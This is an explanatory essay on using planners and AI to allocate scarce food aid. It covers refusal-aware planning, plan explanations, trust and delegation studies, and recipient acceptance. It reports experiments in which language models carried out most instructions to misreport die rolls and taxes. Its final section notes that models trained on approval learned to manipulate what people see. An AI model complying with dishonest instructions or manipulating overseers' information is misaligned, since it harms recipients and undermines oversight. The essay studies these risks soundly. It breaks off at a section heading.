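She may not have the authority to spend all the money this way. If a donor has tied 2,000 of the units to district C, she can feed at most 4,000 people in A and 667 in C, a total of 4,667 instead of 5,333. If her finance office notices the restriction only after the trucks are loaded, the agency has to take back food it has already promised to B.

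She may have the authority to approve the plan but not understand it. She reads in the summary that it feeds 5,333 people, the most the budget allows, and doesn't notice the zero next to C. When the governor of C phones on Wednesday, she learns that she has approved a plan she would have refused if she had understood it.

Her signature also doesn't bind everyone who has to carry out the plan. If a partner organisation's drivers think the road to B is mined, they can refuse to make the trip. The 1,333 people in B then go unfed and the 2,000 units set aside for them are left unspent, although that money could have fed 667 people in C.

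Finally, she may change her mind. By Thursday the trucks have delivered everything in A, and reports of deaths in C persuade her to put C first. She has 2,000 units left, enough for 667 of the 2,000 people there. If she had put C first on Monday, she could have fed all of them. She may be right to respond to the news, but the plan spent the money in an order that left her little to respond with.

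### Planning for refusal

Wu, Ramchurn and colleagues made refusal part of the planning problem in *Agile Planning for Real-World Disaster Response*. In their scenario, a satellite carrying radioactive fuel has crashed near a town. Eight responders must evacuate 17 targets before a radioactive cloud reaches them, and each target needs two responders with particular skills, such as a medic and a firefighter for a casualty. The planner assigns each responder a target and a partner, and any responder can refuse the assignment.

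The usual method, replanning, is to compute the best plan assuming everyone will obey, then compute another whenever somebody refuses. This is slow, and people may dislike the new plan just as much.

Wu and colleagues instead gave their planner a rejection model, which estimates how likely each possible group of people is to refuse a given set of instructions. With three responders, there are eight possibilities, since the people who refuse could be none of them, any one, any two, or all three. The model covers the whole team because one refusal is enough to stop a joint plan. If each of eight responders independently accepts 95 percent of the time, all eight will accept only about 66 percent of the time.

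After a refusal, the planner proposes something else. Each person can refuse up to k times before the team acts, and every round with a refusal costs a fixed penalty C. In simplified form, the planner values a proposal like this:

value = P(nobody refuses) × value of carrying it out + Σ P(exactly group N refuses) × (value of the best next proposal − C)

The sum covers every group N that might refuse. A plan that would rescue fewer people can therefore score higher than one that would rescue more but that the team would probably turn down.

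This makes the problem much larger, because the planner has to keep track of how often each person has refused. By the paper's count, n responders multiply the number of possible situations by kⁿ. With eight responders and k = 3, that is 3⁸, or 6,561. (The model's definitions also allow a count of zero, which would give four values per person and a factor of 65,536.)

Wu and colleagues search in two passes because an ordinary search of so many situations wastes most of its effort on long chains of refusals in which nobody rescues anything. In the first pass, the planner ignores refusals, simulates many possible futures and builds a tree of promising plans. It then multiplies the value of each plan by the chance that everyone accepts it. In the second pass, it works backwards through the tree and adds what to propose next if a particular group refuses. It uses the values of those proposals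 to update the tree, which shifts its preference from instructions that people would probably refuse towards ones they would probably accept.

#### What it gained

In 1,000 simulated runs, the two-pass planner beat replanning by at least 28.3 points and took less time per decision. The paper calls this a 16.6 percent improvement, but that is a percentage of the maximum score of 170. The improvement over replanning's actual score was larger, because replanning scored well below the maximum. The simulated responders refused according to randomly generated preferences, so the result shows that the search works when the planner has a usable rejection model, but not that anyone can build such a model for real people.

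Wu and colleagues also tried both methods on people in a 30-minute outdoor game. The eight people who used the replanning version refused instructions eight times and completed 75 percent of the tasks in 19 minutes. Another eight people used the two-pass version, refused none and completed 80 percent in 17 minutes. Each method was run only once, so the difference could easily come from the people or the day, and the researchers say the pilot was not meant to be statistically conclusive.

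#### What it still assumes

The planner assumes that people eventually comply. Once all the responders have refused k times, the next instruction goes ahead even if they object. Wu and colleagues needed some limit so that the team would reach agreement in time, and people in earlier trials had eventually stopped refusing. But a driver who has refused a mined road three times is unlikely to take it on the fourth request. For food aid, it would be more realistic to assume that the trucks don't move after k refusals.

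The model also assumes that conditions on the ground don't change while people argue. It applies the same penalty C to every refusal, whether a driver refuses because of a mine he has reported or because he dislikes his partner. A planner that only tries to reduce refusals would treat the driver's warning about the mine as just another refusal to prevent, even though it may be the most useful information the agency gets that day.

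### Why people refused

The rejection model in the pilot came from earlier trials of the same game, AtomicOrchid, in which players ran around a university campus with phones. In *Human-Agent Collaboration for Disaster Response*, Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues describe three sessions with eight field players each. The team rescued 8 targets in the session where a human commander gave the orders, and 12 and 11 in the two sessions where a planner gave them under a commander's supervision.

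People don't automatically obey human commanders either. In the session without a planner, the commander sent 43 task instructions. The players discussed only 15 of them, and only two led to a completed rescue, mostly because of confusion and misunderstanding.

In the sessions with the planner, players refused 11 instructions, all of which would have split up an existing team or paired people who were far apart. The suggested partners were on average 86 metres apart in the refused instructions and 12 metres apart in the accepted ones. The planner optimised for shorter journeys but did not account for people's preference for staying with a partner they have already found.

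*In-the-loop or on-the-loop?*, by Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues, gives more detail on what appear to be the same two sessions, so it is not independent evidence. Players followed 91 percent of the instructions that kept their team together, 50 percent of those that gave them a new partner after they finished a task, and only 22 percent of those that interrupted a task. One team, annoyed by an interruption, agreed to ignore the planner from then on. Their decision is a counterexample to the assumption that people comply after enough refusals.

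Many people also refuse without telling anyone. Of 17 instructions to join a distant partner, players rejected 11 by pressing a button and didn't follow another five, so only one worked. An aid agency that counted only formal objections would miss a village committee that signs for the food and then shares it out in its own way.

#### When headquarters approves first

Fischer and colleagues then changed the game so that two people at headquarters had to approve the planner's instructions before the players saw them. Headquarters could edit a plan, ask for a new one, or tell the planner to leave a working team alone. The results changed as follows:

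| | Planner instructs players directly | Headquarters approves first |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions sent | 51 | 39 |
| Accepted by the players | 24 (47%) | 30 (77%) |
| Completed | 21 | 28 |
| Share of all targets rescued | 72% | 70% |

Acceptance rose sharply, but the share of targets rescued stayed about the same. An agency that judged its planner by acceptance alone would see a large improvement here. Part of the rise came from headquarters removing instructions that the players would probably have refused, and the researchers had also improved the phone app.

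Players did not always act on instructions that a principal had approved, either. They refused one of the 39 and didn't properly respond to eight more. Headquarters also sometimes approved plans quickly and without discussion, which broke up teams unnecessarily. The country director would be making the same mistake by approving the plan without noticing the zero next to district C.

The participants were students playing games, and no one's food depended on the outcome. The numbers don't apply to food aid, but people there may refuse the same kinds of changes. An agency that moves an experienced driver to a new crew, or recalls a truck halfway to a village, should expect more resistance than its cost tables indicate.

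#### Letting people put their strategy into the plan

Another way to get a plan that people will follow is to let them shape it before the planner starts. In *Human-Guided Real-Time Multi-Agent Coordination in Dynamic Uncertain Domains*, Maheswaran, Rogers and colleagues tested this in simulated disasters for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams of ten had to rescue injured people and repair gas, power and water stations. Some teams had radios and a planner on tablets, and others had only radios.

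In the first exercises, the users could give the planner little more than an ordered list of sites for the whole team to visit. Their team lost two scenarios to the radio teams, which had much better strategies but carried them out less well. Maheswaran and colleagues then added ways to divide the team, limit what people did at each site, and set conditions such as switching to rescues when fewer than ten minutes remained. With these options, the team with the planner beat the radio teams in later exercises at another location.

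The system's own developers made the comparison, and it covers only a few scenarios, but independent evaluators set the tests. It suggests that people sometimes object to a plan because they had no way to tell the system what strategy they wanted. The system could not yet handle changes to the user's guidance during an operation, which Maheswaran and colleagues list as future work.

### Is the best plan worth proposing?

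The three-district example shows how much the chance of acceptance can matter. Suppose that the three district governors have to agree to any new plan, and that if they refuse, last month's arrangement continues and feeds 2,000 people. If p is the chance that they accept, the expected number of people fed (the average over many such attempts) is:

p × number fed if accepted + (1 − p) × 2,000

The most-people plan would feed 5,333 people, but it gives C nothing. If the governors have a 30 percent chance of accepting it, and 2,000 people are fed if they reject it, the expected number fed is 0.3 × 5,333 + 0.7 × 2,000, or about 3,000. Covering the same share everywhere would feed only 3,724, but with a 90 percent chance of acceptance, the expected number is about 3,552. The equal-share plan therefore feeds about 550 more people in expectation, even though it would feed about 1,600 fewer if both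 plans were sure to be accepted. The most-people plan is the better proposal only if its chance of acceptance is above about 47 percent.

The answer changes if the governors will consider a second proposal after refusing the first:

| What the agency proposes | Expected number fed |
|---|---|
| Most-people plan only | 3,000 |
| Equal coverage only | 3,552 |
| Equal coverage, then the most-people plan if refused | 3,652 |
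| Most-people plan, then equal coverage if refused | 4,086 |

A refusal takes time, and food that arrives late saves fewer people. If one refusal does less harm than losing about 724 rations, it makes sense to try the ambitious plan first. If it does more, the agency should start with equal coverage. The table also assumes that the governors are still 90 percent likely to accept equal coverage after an argument about the first plan, which may be optimistic.

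A plan with a good average can also carry a serious risk. The most-people plan on its own has a 70 percent chance of feeding only 2,000 people. An official who can't risk that outcome might choose equal coverage even if the most-people plan had a somewhat better average.

A more serious problem with planning around refusals is that it rewards people who are able to refuse. If every truck has to pass through A, the governor of A can block any plan, and a planner that takes this into account will give A more. The people in C can't block anything, so their anger doesn't lower p. Once governors notice that a refusal brings a better offer, they will refuse more often, and a planner that learns from past refusals will treat this as a change in what they find acceptable.

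Ignoring refusals doesn't solve this, because the governor of A can still stop the trucks. But the agency can decide which refusals the planner should plan around. The planner should always plan around a driver's report of a mine. If a governor demands a larger share, the agency should refer the demand to a person who can argue with him. The agency could also set a minimum ration for C that the planner may not cut to improve a plan's chance of approval.

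### Can AI predict who will accept?

All of these calculations need a value for p, and an official might ask a language model for it. The best recent test of this is *Fair Like Us?*, which gave models the same questions that 150 people had already answered. Each person imagined being one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. They saw their own share and what it was worth to them, and some also saw what the others got. In three of the five versions of the experiment, people said whether their share was acceptable. In the other two, they said whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate, and keeping it counted as judging it fair.

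Seven models gave the same answer as the matching person between 55 and 67 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a coin flip on a yes-or-no question. Newer and larger models did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent model in the test, matched 61 percent of the answers, while Phi-4-14B, a small and much older model, matched 67 percent. The models were most accurate when a share was very large or very small, which is when most people agree and an official needs little help.

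Most of the models were also consistently too strict. When people could see everyone's share, they judged 86 percent of one set of divisions fair, but GPT-5.6-Terra judged only 19 percent of them fair. Such strictness could lead a planner to reject a good plan. If the governors were actually 60 percent likely to accept the most-people plan, it would feed about 4,000 people on average. A model that estimated the chance at 30 percent would steer the agency to equal coverage, which would feed about 450 fewer people on average.

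The wording of the question affected people's judgments even more than those of most of the models. People judged 73 percent of shares fair when asked whether their share was acceptable, but only 31 percent when they could swap it for another. The same village could therefore call its ration fair or unfair, depending on whether an agency asked "is this ration acceptable?" or "would you rather have what the next village got?"

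Further training on the human answers did not fix the problem. Phi-4 improved on some questions, but mostly by copying the most common answer. Another model, Gemma 3, became less accurate on the swap questions, with its accuracy falling by more than 40 percent. The researchers think the dataset is too small for this kind of training.

Sharing treasure is also very different from sharing food in a famine. Nobody in the experiment was hungrier than anyone else, and most participants lived in the United States or Canada. When the researchers replaced the pirates with refugees and the treasure with disaster relief, the models' answers changed little. This shows that the models are consistent, but real refugees might answer very differently from the participants, who were playing pirates.

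Predicting refusals from earlier refusals looks more promising. In AtomicOrchid, a simple model could learn the pattern of refusals because they depended on distance and on whether a team would be split. An agency with records of which routes drivers turned down and which plans governors sent back could make a similar estimate, and it could be rough. In the three-district example, the official only has to know whether p is above or below 47 percent. If the governors have rejected most earlier plans that left a district with nothing, that is probably enough to decide. If the estimate is close to 47 percent, she can phone the governors.

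### Changing minds by explaining the plan

So far p has been a fixed number, but a good explanation can raise it. Hiding the plan's faults can raise it too, but that is a different matter. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues at Arizona State University propose a precise account of what a good explanation should contain. They start from the idea that a planner and a person often have different pictures of the situation, so a plan that is best in the planner's picture can look like a mistake to the person. In their account, explaining the plan means correcting the person's picture until the plan is the best one there too.

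One example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it will fall over. A person who doesn't know this sees the robot fold its arm for no apparent reason. The shortest sufficient explanation is that the robot can't move unless its arm is tucked. The person misunderstands the robot in other ways, such as not knowing that tucking the arm also lowers the body, but the explanation can leave these out because the plan makes sense without them.

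Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in picture M, and C*(M) the lowest cost of any plan in M. For the planner's plan, C(π, M_planner) = C*(M_planner), but in the person's picture C(π, M_person) > C*(M_person). A complete explanation is a set of corrections, all taken from the planner's picture, that turns M_person into a picture M′ where C(π, M′) = C*(M′). The software searches combinations of corrections for the smallest set that works. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book, defines an explanation in much the same way.

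The same method can explain the most-people plan to the country director. She believes that a ration in C takes 1.2 units to deliver, as it did before a flood. By her figures, supplying A and then C would feed the most people, so a plan that supplies A and then B looks wrong. The explanation is that the bridge is out and a ration in C now takes 3 units. Her population figure for B may also be out of date, but she doesn't need the new one to see why the plan makes sense.

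A short explanation can stop convincing someone who learns more. Suppose the director accepts the point about the bridge and then hears that the markets in C are full of grain. Cash would now seem a cheap way to feed people there, so the plan looks wrong again. The planner's data include the full markets, but also the fact that nobody in C can pay out cash. If the planner had mentioned both the bridge and the cash problem at the start, the news about the markets would not have changed the director's mind. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no remaining correction can overturn it. Such explanations are longer, but an official who has to defend a plan to three governors would be wise to ask for one.

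#### What a correction cannot settle

Chakraborti and colleagues tested how quickly software can find these explanations, but not whether the explanations persuade people. They also assumed that the planner already has a complete description of how the person sees the situation, which in practice it would have to learn. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports earlier research showing that people find some explanations more useful than others of the same length.

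The method also assumes that the planner's model of the situation is right, because it corrects only the person's model. In one session described by Ramchurn and colleagues, the planner calculated that the cloud would reach a target before the players could. The commander sent them anyway and they rescued it, because the planner had underestimated how fast they could run. An explanation based on the planner's figures would have led the commander to abandon a correct decision. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person could respond by correcting the planner, but their method doesn't cover that.

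Correcting facts also doesn't settle a disagreement about goals. If the governor of C thinks the hungriest people should eat first, he can agree with every figure in the plan and still refuse it. In the formal method, the planner could "correct" his goal to feeding the most people, and the plan would then be best in his new picture. But this only tells him the planner's goal and gives him no reason to share it.

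*Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes an approach that suits the governor better, in which a person questions the plan by adding a constraint and the planner shows what would change. The governor could ask why C doesn't get at least 500 rations. The planner would show that it can if B's rations fall from 1,333 to 333, which lowers the total from 5,333 to 4,833. He would then know that 500 rations for his district would mean 1,000 fewer for B. He may still want them, but he and the governor of B can now negotiate over specific amounts.

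The same kind of answer would help an official who wants to override a plan. In one of Fischer and colleagues' games, a headquarters player called the planner's first proposal stupid and replaced three of its four targets with ones close to the radioactive cloud, because he wanted to get the distant targets first. Headquarters had to cancel two of the assignments, two players "died" in the cloud, and the team completed only one of the three. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the planner could simulate a person's changes and show the likely result before anyone acts on them.

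## When do officials and recipients accept a machine's allocation?

Language models are poor at predicting whether people will consider an allocation fair, so researchers have to ask people or watch what they do. Their experiments suggest that people facing a hard decision delegate it more readily to a machine that shares their priorities, and that some delegate to feel less responsible. Recipients' reactions are harder to predict. In a large trial in Indonesia, they preferred allocation by their neighbours to allocation by formula, but in one in Niger they slightly preferred formulas.

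### A machine with the medic's priorities

DARPA set up the In the Moment research programme to find out whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI system that decides as they would. It began with battlefield triage, where medics choose whom to treat first. Two experienced medics may choose different patients without either being wrong, so counting a system's errors is little help in predicting whether a medic would trust it. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust as the willingness to delegate a difficult decision and describes a score for how closely a system's priorities match a person's.

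Researchers start by measuring a medic's priorities with made-up cases. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, measured four priorities: how far the medic favours patients who were not to blame for what happened (merit focus), how far she favours her own unit (affiliation focus), how much she protects her own safety, and whether she would leave her current patients to search for more.

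The next step is to tune an AI to those priorities. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes one programme contractor's method. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each priority, and a simple formula picks the option closest to the medic's profile. Suppose the model rates "treat the victim first" at 0.9 out of 1 on merit focus and "treat the attacker first" at 0.2. For a medic who scores 0.8, the distances are 0.1 and 0.6, so the formula picks treating the victim first. For a medic who scores 0.3, the distances are 0.6 and 0.1, so it picks treating the attacker first.

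A model can also be tuned with just an instruction in the prompt. *ALIGN* (2025) gives the example of an injured thief and the person who tried to stop him. The untuned model treated the thief first because his injuries were worse. When told to weight moral desert heavily, it treated the other person first.

Finally, the medic sees decisions made by several systems, rates how much she trusts each system, and says which she would delegate to. McVay and colleagues recruited 75 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and analysed results from 64. Given a choice between a system tuned to several of their priorities at once and an untuned one, these participants chose the tuned system 85 percent of the time. This matches the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, up from 60 percent.

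The link between alignment and trust was much weaker. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers tuned the system to one priority and 0.23 when they tuned it to several. In both cases, alignment accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in trust ratings (the correlation squared).

The two results are compatible because people who have to choose between two systems can pick one on a slight preference without being confident in it. Suppose one medic rates the tuned system 5 out of 5 and the untuned one 4, while another rates them 2 and 1. Both would choose the tuned system, but most of the variation in their ratings comes from how much they trust machines in general.

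#### What the 85 percent leaves out

The medics were choosing between two machines, so the 85 percent figure doesn't show how many would rather have asked a colleague or made the decision themselves. An agency needs to know that before it delegates anything. A country director might prefer a planner that shares her priorities to one that doesn't, and still want to write the plan herself.

A close match between a system and the person in charge also isn't always desirable. A medic with a high affiliation focus treats her own unit first, and a system tuned to her will do the same. An official who favours her home district would probably like a planner that favoured it too, but people in a hungrier district next door would have no reason to like it.

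A planner can share an official's judgement and still be inaccurate. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person should weigh how well an agent's values match her own against how accurate its beliefs are and what actions it can take. A planner that agrees with the director about putting the hungriest first is of little use if its forecast picks the wrong district, while one with slightly different priorities and a much better forecast might feed more of the people the director cares about. The paper also argues that trusting an agent with every problem that might arise requires near-perfect agreement on values and complete trust in its knowledge, which are rarely present.

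A planner can also agree with an official for the wrong reasons. Suppose two planners both send food to district C this month, one because hunger is worst there and the other because the road is open. Their plans will differ once the road closes. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) can separate agreement on decisions from agreement on reasons. Each participant sees three AI advisors, one that matches both her decision and her reasons, one that matches only the decision, and one that matches only the reasons. She then says whether she would consult each one, let it draft a message for her to review, or let it act for her. In the Moment's forced choice doesn't distinguish between these degrees of delegation, although an official might be willing to consult an advisor but not to let it act for her.

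#### The UK trials

British researchers ran a version of the experiment in October 2025, at barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the work and was published by Dstl, the UK defence laboratory that collaborated on it with DARPA. The researchers measured participants' priorities in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. These priorities included merit and affiliation focus, as in the American study, and the weight participants gave to the length and quality of a patient's remaining life. Participants then reviewed the decisions of a "medic" whose priorities either matched theirs or didn't, and said whether they would trust that medic enough to delegate. They learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

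Hiding the AI keeps participants who dislike machines from judging the system more harshly for being one, so any difference between the matched and mismatched versions should come from the versions' priorities. But this design can't detect whether a medic who would delegate to a colleague with certain priorities would refuse a machine with the same ones. This matters for an aid agency, which could hardly keep its planner secret from the officials who sign the plans.

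Dstl described the trials in March 2026 without publishing results, and UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still under way.

### Handing a hard choice to a machine

Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, used real aid money to compare delegating to an AI with delegating to a person, a comparison that In the Moment leaves out. Participants chose between donating $5 for a mosquito net to protect one child from malaria and $7 for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers paid out the chosen donation for one participant in ten. Before choosing, some participants could hand the decision to an AI, and others could hand it to another participant. Anyone who did so would never learn which donation went ahead.

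Among 800 participants, mostly students, 17 percent of those who could hand the decision to the AI did so, compared with 7 percent of those who could hand it to a person. In larger samples from Germany and the United States, the corresponding figures were 28 and 18 percent. Most people in every group decided for themselves.

With real money at stake, delegation to the AI rose from 26 to 30 percent, while delegation to a person fell from 21 to 16 percent. Participants also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions slightly higher when the money was real (2.81 out of 5 instead of 2.63), but only if they had the option of delegating to it. The researchers had assigned participants at random, and those deciding about real money knew no more about the AI than the others did. Hüholt and Szech conclude that some people talked themselves into a better opinion of the AI because that made it easier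 to pass on the responsibility.

In the student sample, 44 percent of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because they thought it would make a better decision, and only 19 percent mentioned handing over responsibility. Yet the AI was a neural network trained to imitate participants who had decided for themselves. Those who delegated didn't know this and had no evidence that it would decide better than they would.

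An official choosing which district loses its rations is in a similar position, with far more at stake. In the larger samples, 41 percent of people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 17 percent of those who found it very easy. If officials behave the same way, they will be most eager to use a planner for the decisions that most need a person to be accountable. The comparison is weaker because the human delegate was a stranger with no expertise, while an official can usually ask a colleague who knows the district.

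People are less favourable to machines when someone else does the delegating. Hüholt and Szech review earlier studies in which outside observers disliked leaving moral choices to machines. They also cite an experiment by Freisinger and Schneider on a hypothetical layoff decision, in which people whose jobs were at risk tended to prefer a human decision-maker. Recipients could therefore dislike an AI planner even if the officials using it like it.

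### How a goal can hide a request

An official may also like a planner because it lets her get a biased result without ordering one. The best evidence on this comes from games about cheating for small sums. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed people ten die rolls and paid them 1 cent for each point they reported, so a false report of a six always paid best. Some people reported the rolls themselves and others had a machine do it. The share who were honest depended on how they instructed the machine:

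| Method | What the participant did | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll herself | 95% |
| Rules | Stated which number to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment gave people the choice of whether to delegate. About half did, and the results for that half were much the same.

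The last figure overstates the problem somewhat. The dial had seven settings, and only the one for full accuracy counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would have counted as honest about 14 percent of the time. But Köbis and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of counting honest people, so the scoring doesn't account for it. Their explanation is that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. A person who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" knows exactly what she has asked for, whereas one who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine.

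AI food planners can take instructions in the same three ways, as rules, examples or goals. Suppose an official wants to favour district A because its governor is a friend. With rules, she would have to write "give A a fifth more than its need", which anybody could read. With examples, she could train the planner on the years when A did especially well. With a goal, she could ask for the plan that "best preserves stability", knowing that A's governor is the one most likely to cause trouble. The planner might then send A the extra food without anyone having ordered it to.

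This is an extrapolation from a die game in which participants could earn at most 60 cents, gained from the cheating themselves, and deprived no district of food. Officials also work with auditors and colleagues who may question a strange goal. Still, an agency can reduce the temptation with little effort by requiring principals to state each district's weight as a number, with a reason, before the planner runs. In the experiment, participants still cheated when they specified rules, but much less than when they set goals.

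#### Clerks who refuse and machines that comply

Köbis and colleagues then had people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. In the die game, people didn't ask machines to cheat more often than they asked humans to. When people could cheat on a tax that went to the Red Cross, they requested slightly more cheating from machines than from humans.

Across the two games, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of instructions to cheat fully, although the researchers paid them to comply. The language models carried out about 60 percent in the tax game and 95 percent in the die game. In the die game, three of the four models still mostly cheated after a general reminder about honesty. In the tax game, the reminder made all but one of the models mostly honest when it came at the end of the user's message. An explicit ban on misreporting, also placed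 at the end of the user's message, worked best in both games. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer systems have replaced, so the exact rates are out of date.

A clerk who refuses to falsify a list protects the people on it, even if the agency never asked him to. If an AI planner replaces him, the agency has to preserve that protection by writing down what the planner must never do, such as giving a district less weight because of who governs it. Specific prohibitions like this would probably be more dependable than general principles about fairness.

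*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to machines made people behave better in a game where everyone may lose if the group contributes too little. But those players shared the loss, whereas an official who shortchanges district C doesn't go hungry herself.

### Neighbours or a formula?

Recipients rarely get to choose who divides the food. *Exploring the roles of trust and social group preference on the legitimacy* uses a common definition of trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, but recipients are vulnerable to the planner whether they are willing or not. Researchers therefore study recipients' acceptance mostly through complaints, satisfaction and what people say about the method. The best evidence comes from trials that compared simple formulas with human judgement. These trials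 are closer to what aid agencies do than asking people about AI in general.

In the best-known trial, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012, *Targeting the Poor*) randomly assigned 640 Indonesian villages to one of three ways of choosing who would get a one-off payment of about $3. In some villages, a formula called a proxy means test scored the households. In others, residents met and ranked every household from richest to poorest. The rest used a hybrid, in which residents ranked the households and the formula then checked those near the bottom.

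The formula misclassified about 30 percent of households, judged by their consumption, and the community meetings misclassified about 33 percent. This difference was too small to have much effect on poverty in a typical programme. But people were clearly happier with the meetings, and villages that used them had about 60 percent fewer complaints than villages that used the formula.

Favouritism didn't explain the extra errors. The researchers invited only local leaders to some of the meetings, and those meetings were no more likely to favour the leaders' relatives. Residents seemed to have a different idea of poverty. Their rankings matched people's views of their own poverty more closely than the formula's did. Some of the meetings' "errors" may therefore have been disagreements between the village and the researchers about who was poor, as with the widows in Bangladesh.

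In Niger, by contrast, local people slightly preferred formulas to community selection, though they thought well of all three methods tested. Premand and Schnitzer (2021), in *Efficiency, Legitimacy, and Impacts of Targeting Methods*, randomly assigned villages in a national cash programme to community selection, a proxy means test, or a formula meant to find households short of food. The proxy means test was best at finding households with low consumption, and the methods did about equally well on other measures of welfare. The programme improved food security most among households the proxy means test had selected.

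Premand and Schnitzer found signs that people had manipulated the community selection and that the selectors sometimes knew too little about other households. Comparing lists from several committees in the same village reduced these problems.

The results may differ partly because Niger's payments were larger. The Indonesian payment was a single $3, whereas Niger's programme paid households every month for two years, which gives people much more reason to lobby a committee. The meetings and village politics also differed. Neither trial varied these things on purpose, so this explanation is a guess. It still suggests that an agency should be careful about using a small pilot to predict how people will react to a large programme, since neighbours who rank each other amicably for a small sum may not do so for a winter's food.

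In Niger, the differences between the methods were small compared with the number of poor households that got nothing because the money ran out. Changing the selection method may do little to reduce people's anger if they are mostly angry about the shortage.

#### Feelings about the chooser

Healthcare research helps explain why recipients might accept a machine in one place and reject it in another. In *Who is more trustworthy?*, people trusted a human triage doctor more than an AI one, partly because the AI felt more distant. When they saw the AI as more humanlike, they trusted it about as much as the human doctor. A warmer manner may therefore make recipients more willing to accept a machine's allocation, even if their rations are no better.

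Machines have a different appeal when people suspect human decision-makers of bias. *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* asked people to describe in their own words what makes a good decision-maker when care is scarce. They credited machines with being free of bias more often than they credited humans. This belief can be wrong, as with the families in Telangana whose records the software linked to a stranger's car. But it is consistent with the trial in Niger, where people had reason to worry about manipulation and slightly preferred a formula. Recipients' opinions of an AI planner may depend largely on who would otherwise decide the allocation.

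If a survey's only question is "do you trust AI to allocate food?", respondents have to imagine who would allocate it otherwise. One may picture a kind nurse and another an official appointed through family connections. An agency would learn more by naming the actual alternative, such as the village committee that drew up last year's list, and by also surveying families that got nothing.

### Letting people build the algorithm

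Designers can also build recipients' views into the planner. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this in *WeBuildAI* with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers take surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had to decide which organisation should get each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves the volunteer a long drive, but another may serve poorer people or have waited longer.

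The researchers worked with a small group of staff, volunteers, donors and people from the receiving organisations. They built the algorithm in these steps:

1. Choose the factors. Participants helped to decide what should count, including travel time, poverty and access to food in the area, the size of the organisation, and how long it had gone without a donation.
2. Model each person. Each participant saw dozens of pairs of organisations and chose which should get a donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rules.
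3. Let each person check the result. Participants compared the model that had learned from their choices with the rules they had written, and picked the one that represented them better. Most picked the learned model.
4. Let the models vote. When a donation arrives, each model ranks all the organisations, and the algorithm combines the rankings.
5. Leave the last step to a person. The algorithm gives the charity's dispatcher a list of the highest-scoring organisations to choose from.

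The vote uses a method called the Borda count. With three organisations, a model gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count, and on average gave staff 46 percent, receiving organisations 24 percent, volunteers 19 percent and donors 11 percent. Here is an invented case with a nearby pantry, a shelter in a poor district, and a school that has waited for weeks, treating each group as a single voter:

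| Group (weight) | Pantry | Shelter | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (46%) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Receiving organisations (24%) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteers (19%) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Donors (11%) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 0.60 | 1.35 | 1.05 |

The shelter wins. If all four groups had equal votes, the three organisations would tie with a score of 1 each. The weights therefore decide the result here, and someone must still decide how much weight a participatory planner gives each group's opinion.

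When Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on past donations, it assigned more food to organisations in poor areas with little access to food than the staff had, without making the volunteers' drives longer. Because the test used only past data, it doesn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips or whether fewer people would have gone hungry.

In interviews, participants tended to see the process as fair, and building the models made them more aware of how hard the charity's decisions were. Staff also discovered that their decisions had been inconsistent with one another's. But the participants had spent hours working on the algorithm. A pantry manager who joined the following year would have had no part in that work, and might see only a score that ranked her pantry last. The people who ate the food had a say mostly through the organisations that served them.

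An aid agency could adapt the method by consulting herders, displaced families and people it had dropped from its lists, as well as village leaders. It would have to repeat the process as conditions changed, since a family's views on waiting times may be different in a famine. It could also publish each group's weight, so that people who objected to the result would know what to dispute.

A newer project collects such judgements from a much wider public. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a model designed to learn from Allot, a cross-cultural study in which participants work through 27 dilemmas about scarce humanitarian aid. The study records each choice, how long it took and how confident the person was. It then breaks the choices down into seven criteria, and afterwards tells participants that this breakdown is itself a value judgement. So far the researchers have tested the model on an artificial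 population whose preferences they set themselves. This test can show whether the model recovers those preferences, but not whether recipients would accept its plans. Anyone with forty minutes can take part in Allot anonymously, and a volunteer who has never gone hungry may divide food differently from a mother in Burhakaba.

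## Can a planner win approval it does not deserve?

A planner can make approval more likely by producing a plan that the principal would prefer if she had all the facts, or by changing which facts she sees. A score that counts only approvals does not distinguish between them. In experiments, language models trained on people's approval have learned to change what people see. Human review offers some protection, but the best evidence for this comes from an office where the reviewers had information of their own.

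### What leaving out District C gains

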